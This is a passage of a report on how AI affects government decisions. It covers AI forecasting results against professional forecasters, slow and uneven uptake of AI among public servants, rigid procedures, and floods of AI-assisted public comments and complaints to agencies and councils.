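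People also withhold information when their interests conflict. In the job experiment, members earned the bonus together, so they had no reason to hide anything. But a company that tells regulators it needs three years to comply may know that it needs only one, and a tool that summarises what everyone has said would repeat the false figure.

Some agreements fail because neither side trusts the other to keep them. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide from a careers advice organisation, cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often go to war even when both sides would be better off with a settlement, because they can't reliably share information or make credible commitments. Two governments might both want to slow their AI programmes, for example, but each may expect the other to cheat. Forethought suggests using AI systems to check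 compliance in such cases, including AI inspectors that wouldn't leak a country's secrets.

### AI forecasters and skilled people

AI has improved quickly at forecasting, which is mostly a problem of information. In forecasting tournaments, people and AI systems (bots) estimate the probability of events, such as whether an American state will restrict data centres, and organisers compare the estimates with what happened. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the estimate and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.2², or 0.04, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

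Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of leading bots with a team of professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
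| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in summer 2026 was so small that chance could easily explain it, and four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. The choice of bot also matters a lot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a ministry that bought an average one would get much worse forecasts than the headline result suggests.

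Other results from 2026 also show AI catching up. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that on 20 April the best AI system on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scored 67.9, where higher is better. Superforecasters, the people with the best records, scored 70.9. In July the institute concluded that AI had probably reached parity. On 5 September an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. De Neufville, who works with one of the companies that make the bots, now considers the contest close in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), having written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people.

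But tournament questions differ from those of a legislator, who wants to know what would happen if a bill passed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought in late 2026 that AI was still behind the best people, and they were preparing a new test.

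Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead legislators about a law's effect. Suppose a parliament is most likely to pass an emergency AI law in a year with many AI accidents. A good forecaster would then expect more accidents if the law passes than if it doesn't, even if the law prevents some of them.

Forecasts about AI may be especially unreliable. In an experiment that began in 2021, both AI experts and superforecasters greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). By the second year the AI experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. An AI that merely matches superforecasters could make the same mistake, and a government that relied on it would then regulate too late.

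### From a forecast to a decision

AI makes forecasts much faster to get. Hiring superforecasters can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. Anthony Vassalo, who co-directs the forecasting initiative at the research organisation RAND, said people would need months just to make first forecasts on all the questions it follows (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes*, 2025). But saving three weeks would shorten a two-year lawmaking process by only about 3%. Forecasting tournaments measure accuracy, and there seems to be no public case of a ministry or parliament deciding sooner because of an AI forecast.

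Forecasts could help more by letting officials start earlier. A 2015 study, as reported by Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If AI gave every ministry that skill, some could begin work on a problem up to 240 days earlier and finish the rule that much sooner, even though each stage of lawmaking would take as long as before.

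That requires politicians to act on a probability. In the water case, ministers commissioned a review after years of public anger over sewage. An earlier forecast of sewage spills might not have created the pressure to act. Somebody also has to ask the right question 300 days ahead. In forecasting tournaments, the organisers do this.

### Tools for strategic awareness

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) proposes three tools that would help people see what is happening and what might come next, which it calls strategic awareness:

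- "Ambient superforecasting" would work like a search engine. Someone might ask how good UK AI will be in two years, and the software would turn this into precise questions, look up similar past cases and give probabilities.
- "Scenario planning on tap" would play out a possible decision hundreds of times. AI models would act as the main parties, another model would referee, and the software would report the turning points.
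- "Automated OSINT" (open-source intelligence) would use public records to suggest why a company or government had done something.

Forecasting is the easiest of these to improve, because developers can compare predictions with events and correct the system. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then, and any bias in the referee would affect every run. The third tool would work least well where people have the most to hide, but it might still expose a company that exaggerates how long it needs to comply, for example by finding that the company had told investors a different date.

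80,000 Hours divides such tools into epistemic tools, which help people work out what is true or likely, and coordination tools, which help groups with competing interests reach agreements. It argues that helpful tools should arrive early, and that wars and the slow response to climate change show how badly people currently make decisions. It suggests that a few hundred people should work on the tools for now, because the field is still immature.

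In its guide, 80,000 Hours considers the objections that better forecasting could help AI systems plan dangerous actions and that malicious people could use the tools. On malicious use, it guesses that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed cooperation and that few people want to do harm. That may be true, but interests can conflict without malice. A company that lobbies for a later deadline may understand the situation and simply prefer the delay. If many delays in lawmaking happen for this reason, better information will shorten fewer of them than the guide's reasoning suggests.

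### Planning as a group exercise

A reader of Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, the newsletter version of the proposals, objected to automating scenario planning. The reader, who has worked in the field, thinks the main value often comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future. If software did the planning, decision-makers could lose the skill, and future generations might feel less real to them. They might also consider fewer options, because people with local knowledge would no longer take part and the attitude would be "The computer has handled it, these are the 4 options". The British civil service trains many policymakers in these methods, and the reader fears that the training would end if it seemed unnecessary.

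Some evidence supports the objection. The Turkish pupils who practised maths with a plain chatbot solved more problems but did worse on the later test, so officials who only read finished scenarios may also learn less than those who write them. Forethought itself notes that scenario planning has always been more about stretching people's thinking than about accurate prediction, and a minister who skims a summary may get little of that benefit.

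But bringing people together isn't enough. In the job experiment, groups without AI found the right candidate only a third of the time. Groups with AI did better, though their members still did all the thinking about the candidates, which suggests using AI to support the planners instead of replacing them.

To test whether reading AI-written scenarios prepares officials as well as a workshop does, researchers could randomly assign teams of officials to attend a workshop, read a set of scenarios, or attend a workshop that starts from those scenarios. Three months later, every team would face the same surprise, such as a medical chatbot giving dangerous advice in several hospitals. The researchers would time how long each team took to choose a response and ask independent experts to judge the responses. If reading alone is less effective, the teams that only read the scenarios should be slower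 or choose worse responses.

Automating the workshop in a planning exercise would probably save little time. Suppose an exercise takes six weeks to prepare and two days to hold. AI could do much of the preparation and leave the workshop as it is. Automating the workshop too would save only two more days.

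## Slow take-up and added workload in public bodies

In the forecasting and mediation experiments, people used AI because researchers gave it to them. In government offices, officials can ignore a tool, and their managers can leave it unapproved for years. Members of the public also use AI to write to the government, so even if a department learns to read correspondence ten times faster, the volume may grow just as much.

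### How many officials use AI

Estimates of how many public employees use AI vary widely, partly because the surveys cover different groups and use different questions. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reports the annual staff survey of the British civil service. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* (Makridis) uses data on American employees from the polling company Gallup. The Washington think tank ITIF (2026) published a ten-country survey that Google sponsored. *GenAI on the rise* (Global Government Forum, 2025) covers British public servants in three kinds of office job, and the NZ Herald reports a survey by New Zealand's Public Service Association, a union.

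| Source | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunton | 343,961 civil servants at 102 UK organisations | Whether AI saves them an hour or more a week | 27% said yes |
| Makridis | US public-sector employees | How often they use AI at work | 43% at least a few times a year, 21% daily or several times a week |
| ITIF | 3,335 public servants in 10 countries | Their own use, and their government's | Over 70% use AI, 18% think governments use it effectively |
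| Global Government Forum | UK public servants in finance, transformation and digital jobs | Generative AI in daily work | Over half use it, over 40% have met errors it caused |
| NZ Herald | 900 union members | AI in their workplace | 55% said it was in use, 94% said their own use was self-initiated |

The British staff survey is by far the largest of the five and the only one that included a question about time. Nearly three quarters of its respondents did not report saving even an hour a week, which is less than 3% of a working week. Officials in the Copilot trial had estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day, but all of them had been given a licence.

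The share of staff who reported saving an hour varied widely between departments. It was 57% at the technology ministry, 22% at the tax authority and 6.5% at the Scottish courts service. At the Treasury and the Department for Business and Trade, it was at least half. These ministries write a lot of policy, so low take-up is probably not the main cause of delays in policymaking.

All five surveys questioned employees, so they don't show how many elected legislators use AI or how many institutions have built it into their procedures. At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse public comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. The Joint Research Centre's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), based on 31 interviews, found that many civil servants already use AI to draft emails and summarise reports, while most administrations are still working out how to use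 it strategically.

Individual use of AI may do little for work that people do together. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) covers American employees in general. Frequent AI users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in collaboration, which takes up much of the time in lawmaking.

### The gap between government and business

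In late 2025, 43% of American public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year, compared with 41% in the private sector. Frequent use was less common in the public sector, at 21% compared with 25%. Government has an advantage in this comparison because a larger share of its staff do office work, for which AI is most useful. In finance, where most jobs are also desk jobs, 40% of employees used AI frequently.

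The two sectors differ more in how they manage AI. Only 37% of public employees said their organisation had a clear AI strategy, compared with 53% in the private sector. In public bodies that had adopted AI, 65% of staff whose managers actively supported it used it frequently, compared with 37% of staff with little support. Managers may be more supportive in offices where AI is more useful anyway, so their support probably explains only part of that gap. More recent figures in Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* put use among all American workers at 52% in the second quarter of 2026, without separating public from private employees.

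Lizka Vaintrob, who co-wrote the proposal to develop helpful AI tools sooner, argued in 2025 that the US government was falling behind business in adopting AI and that the gap would probably widen. Between 2017 and 2023, AI jobs rose from 0.5% to 2% of private-sector job advertisements but stayed near 0.25% of public-sector ones. In late 2024, 12% of 839 IT decision-makers in government, education, health care and non-profits said their organisation had adopted generative AI.

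Vaintrob expects the gap to grow because its causes persist. Agencies are short of technical staff, buy software slowly and run old computer systems under strict security rules. Officials who try something new risk blame if it fails and gain little if it works. Companies that profit from AI can use the profits and experience to adopt more of it.

If AI progress speeds up, the same delay leaves an agency further behind. An agency using year-old models is behind by a factor of eight if AI capabilities double every four months, and by a factor of 64 if they double every two months.

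Vaintrob worries more about control than office efficiency. A government without capable AI and people who understand it might be unable to check AI companies' safety claims and could come to depend on those companies. If it delays adoption until a crisis, it will have to rush, with less testing and less bargaining power. But Vaintrob also thinks hasty adoption could let outsiders subvert government systems or cause serious failures. The recommendations therefore favour measures that improve both speed and safety, such as hiring technical staff and simplifying purchasing. In case adoption stays slow anyway, Vaintrob suggests organising teams of experts whom agencies could borrow in an emergency and developing ways to govern AI that don't rely on the federal government.

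The Gallup figures suggest that the gap in individual use is smaller than Vaintrob feared. Individual use in the public sector rose from 17% in mid-2023 to 43% in late 2025. The figures fit Vaintrob's argument better for organisations. If officials use chatbots about as much as other workers but their employers have no plan for AI, governments will save a few minutes here and there and make few of the changes to procedure that could lead to earlier decisions.

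### The cascade of rigidity

Better tools may achieve little if agencies' procedures stop them being used. Jennifer Pahlka, a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center think tank, makes this case in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024). She argues that sensible laws become rigid as they pass down a hierarchy, because each layer turns them into more specific instructions and nobody wants to be responsible for an exception.

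Pahlka's main example is FISMA, a US law on information security. It gives government software teams a list of about 300 security measures, from which they are meant to choose the ones that suit their project, but teams routinely have to implement all 300. Several layers of managers must sign before a website or program can launch, and most of them lack the expertise to judge which measures it needs. Approving all 300 protects a manager if something goes wrong, because one who approved only 60 would have to explain the other 240. Implementing the full list adds months and sometimes years, and takes time away from testing, so she thinks it makes the software less secure as well as late.

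Hiring works in a similar way. In 2017 a Pentagon technology team ran a contest to find security flaws in its software, and Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers. When he applied for a job there, a human resources officer who did not recognise the programming tools on his résumé rejected him. He was advised to sell computers in a shop for a few years and then reapply. The team got him hired only after increasingly senior officials intervened.

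Pahlka feared that rules on government use of AI would follow the same pattern. President Biden's 2023 executive order asked agencies to consult the public, study effects on equity, and let people appeal against AI decisions or opt out. She considers each step reasonable on paper, but US rulemaking with public comment takes four years on average, and an AI tool put through a similar consultation would be obsolete long before agencies could use it. Read literally, the order might also have covered the machines the postal service has used to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s.

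In her view, loosening the rules is not enough, because agencies also need people who understand their own systems. When she worked on California's unemployment insurance backlog in 2020, none of the department's 5,000 staff understood how all its IT systems fitted together, although the department had spent eleven years preparing to buy a replacement.

Pahlka relies on cases she knows well, and these can't show how much of the typical delay comes from layers of procedure. Federal policy has changed since she wrote. Makridis says that memorandum M-25-21 moved agencies away from treating AI mainly as a risk to manage. This change offers a partial test of Pahlka's view. If lack of capacity is the deeper problem, agencies with few technical staff will gain little from the new freedom.

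### Using AI to strip out procedure

One reply to Pahlka is that AI can remove some of the layers itself. San Francisco's search for unnecessary reports is an example, and Vaintrob suggests building automatic checks into government AI systems so that officials spend less time on compliance. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on AI and US administrative law, proposes a similar change for public comments. AI would group them by the issues they raise, count form letters as a sign of public feeling, and record how the agency answered each objection. The paper argues that this could speed up rulemaking without giving the public less say.

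In the security example, a tool that searched the law for excessive requirements would find nothing to delete, because the law never required all 300 measures. The delay came from managers protecting themselves, which searching the law can't reveal.

AI could still help by doing the compliance work faster. If it completed the paperwork for all 300 measures in two weeks instead of six months, the software would launch earlier under the same rules. But faster paperwork might also give managers less reason to ask whether they need it, and make it easier for them to add more measures.

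Approvals are harder to speed up than drafting. If a document needs eight approvals and waits a week for each, a tool that cuts drafting from three days to an hour still leaves eight weeks of waiting. Requiring only four approvals would cut the wait to four weeks. AI could identify managers who have never rejected a document, but someone with authority would have to remove them from the approval list, perhaps over their objections.

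### More letters, and longer ones

Public comments on US rules had multiplied long before chatbots. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted the comments published on regulations.gov, the main federal website for them. The average was about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. The number of dockets, the files for individual rules, did not rise to match. A few controversial rules attracted huge organised campaigns, and this now happens more often.

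These counts can mislead. Agencies joined the website gradually, so the early figures are uncertain. The site also excludes the Federal Communications Commission, which received more than 20 million comments about net neutrality, largely because of bots. Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that people could inflate the site's running totals until September 2026, because anyone who attached a file could claim to represent up to 999,999 people. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true number was a little over 164,000.

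In Britain, the clearest change is that complaints to councils have become longer. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, quotes Deborah Evans, who heads an association of 5,600 council lawyers. She said that complaints used to be about two pages long and that most are now around ten times that length. The longest she knew of was 200 pages. Some complaints cite foreign laws or cases that don't exist. A caseworker for one Labour MP estimated that AI was involved in half of the emails her office receives.

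Where councils and agencies have published numbers, the increases vary:

- Transport for London received 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26. This was a record, but only 5% above the previous one.
- Newport's council leader reported a 90% rise in valid complaints that appeared to be AI-assisted and a 77% rise in invalid ones, according to Thomas, in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*. He gave percentages only, and a rise from 10 complaints to 19 would also be 90%.

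Officials can only guess which letters are AI-assisted, usually from their length, bullet points and stock phrases. The Newport figures suggest that some of the extra work is worth doing, since chatbots help people with real grievances put them into words.

Planning offices have the same problem. Haycock, a lawyer at Burges Salmon, writes in *AI In Planning Casework* (2026) that people increasingly send extremely long AI-written objections that contain factual errors. Neighbours who would once have signed one joint letter now send many similar ones. Handling these objections could use up some of the time that other AI tools save. The UK government is testing a prototype that it hopes will cut the time for deciding household planning applications from eight weeks to four, according to Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England’s planning system*.

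Põhja-Pärnumaa, a rural municipality in Estonia, is the clearest example of a delayed decision. ERR News' *Courts, local government being inundated with sometimes comedic AI-generated submissions* reports that the municipality suddenly received extremely long submissions while considering wind farm applications, which held up the whole process. Municipality head Madis Koit said that officials could not go ahead until they had responded to people's opinions, and that answering hundreds of AI-generated questions brought other work to a halt. He did not say how long the delay lasted.

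A flood of comments may have led southern California's regional air quality board to reject a proposed rule in June 2025. The agency had spent nearly two years on the proposal, which would have added a fee to gas water heaters and furnaces. The board normally receives a handful of comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing this one through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered campaign software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the agency.

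The vote was 7 to 5, so one member changing sides would have tied it, but nobody can show that the emails decided it. One member who voted against the proposal objected to its cost for households, and the consultant who claimed credit for the result sells such campaigns. Wilkins also notes in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that it isn't clear where in the campaign CiviClick used AI. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) describes a smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten residents said messages in their names were forged.

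Parliaments are better protected than councils against large volumes of AI-written text, because only members can table amendments. If members used AI to write thousands of them, the parliament could change its rules, but a council can't decide to stop receiving letters.

### Ten times cheaper, ten times as many

The real figures from the water review can be used to work out how added volume affects the savings. Suppose a later model sorts responses at a tenth of Consult's cost, but AI makes responding so easy that ten times as many people respond.

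| Case | Responses | Sorting bill | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The water review | 50,000 | £240 | 22 hours |
| Tenfold cheaper, tenfold more, checking in proportion | 500,000 | £240 | 220 hours |
| Tenfold cheaper, tenfold more, checking a sample of fixed size | 500,000 | £240 | 22 hours |

The price cut and the extra volume cancel out, so the sorting bill stays at £240. If checking time grows with volume, one person needs about six weeks instead of three days. If the responses also become ten times longer, as Evans says council complaints have, checking could take 2,200 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Faster models would not reduce this time, because people do the reading.

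Officials can avoid the extra checking by reading a fixed-size sample, which works about as well for finding common themes in a large pile of letters as in a small one. But samples can miss rare points, as in the transport department's example, and this becomes more likely as the number of letters grows. A random sample of 500 has a 1% chance of including a particular letter among 50,000 and a 0.1% chance among 500,000.

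How much work the extra responses create depends largely on whether they contain new arguments. If 450,000 of them repeat the same ten points, a tool that groups them by issue can leave officials with little extra to do. US law helps because agencies have to consider the substance of comments, not their number. But campaign software such as CiviClick's increasingly varies the wording of each letter, so simple searches for copies miss them. AI that groups comments by meaning should handle these letters better. It would help less with hundreds of separate, plausible questions like those in the Estonian case, because someone has to answer each one.

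A filter strict enough for the most overloaded agencies could also discard useful comments at others. Spangher and colleagues found that about 30% of commenters on US rules bring specialised knowledge. They also found that more than 70% of the comments in their collection went to the Federal Communications Commission alone, so most agencies are not overwhelmed.

### One submission per person

Chris Schmitz, the Hertie School researcher who suggested limiting each citizen to one submission, worries that floods of AI-written submissions could make consultations meaningless. Governments hold consultations partly to show that the public had a say. If ministers can't tell whether 20,000 objections come from 20,000 people or from one lobbyist, supporters and opponents of a rule can both dismiss the result.

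His limit would stop one person from sending a hundred objections to a neighbour's extension, but it would not have stopped the California campaign by itself, because those emails arrived under thousands of different names. The agency would also have had to confirm that each person existed and had written the message. Some countries could do this with a national digital identity system, but elsewhere the check might take longer than reading the message, and could put off people who fear the government or struggle with online forms.

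One submission can be 200 pages long, so officials would need a word limit as well. These limits seem fair for a short planning objection, but a trade union or a group of engineers commenting on a complicated safety rule may need many pages, and may notice a second problem after sending its first comment. An office could give organisations more room than individuals, but it would then have to decide which organisations deserve it.

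Schmitz doesn't think limits or sorting tools are enough. He told Stokel-Walker that the current tools are "patchwork solutions" and that he sees little systematic thought about AI's long-term effects on public participation. He also sees an opportunity, because AI makes it much easier for people to deal with the state. He says governments could win back a lot of trust by designing for that, and could lose more if they don't.

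### Distrust and extra safeguards

In an August 2025 survey that Stokel-Walker cites, only 29% of people in Britain trusted the government to use AI accurately and fairly. Part of this is distrust of governments generally. Edelman, a public relations firm that surveys trust every year, found that governments were more distrusted than trusted in 11 of 28 countries. People may also know little about how the government uses AI. BriefGlance's *UK Public Sector AI Adoption Lags* reports a late-2025 survey of 1,000 UK citizens in which 75% could not name any way the government uses it. In the same survey, the National Health Service had a net trust rating of 63% for its use of AI, so views depend heavily on the institution.

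Distrust could slow decisions if it led governments to add checks before officials may use a tool. Pahlka's account suggests how a few sensible checks could turn into years of delay. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, wants people to verify the themes that a consultation tool produces, and officials to declare when they have used AI. Verifying the themes took only 22 hours in the water review. Consulting the public about each tool before using it, as agencies might have done under the 2023 order, would take far longer.

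So far the new British safeguards deal mostly with AI-written submissions, and seem to respond more to officials' experience of errors and padding than to public opinion. North Norfolk's council makes planning applicants declare any use of generative AI because of what it calls "AI-driven bulking", according to Forecourt Trader's *Council warns artificial intelligence can hinder planning applications*. The Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals in England, introduced declarations in 2024 and had revised its guidance twice by September 2026. People who use AI must now say what they used it for, identify the affected passages and confirm that they checked them. In cases about major infrastructure, inspectors can reject submissions that omit this information.

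These rules add work for people who write submissions but may save time for the officials who read them. One rule limits the savings from AI tools, because a council that uses AI to summarise the public's responses must still give the inspector the originals, and someone may end up reading both.

Pahlka describes a way to earn trust without relying on safeguards. In 2024 the US tax authority piloted a free online filing service for people on low incomes. Its staff built the service with colleagues from across government and, as far as Pahlka knew, without AI. Of the users who answered a survey, 86% said the service had increased their trust in the agency. They had chosen to use it, so they may have viewed it more favourably than most taxpayers would. Still, a working service might do more than another layer of approval to make people accept AI in government.

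On 26 October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, opened a study of how agencies receive, publish and answer public comments, including the algorithmic tools they use. It gave the public 63 days to respond, according to the National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input*. The study may soon lead to new recommendations, but agencies don't have to follow them.
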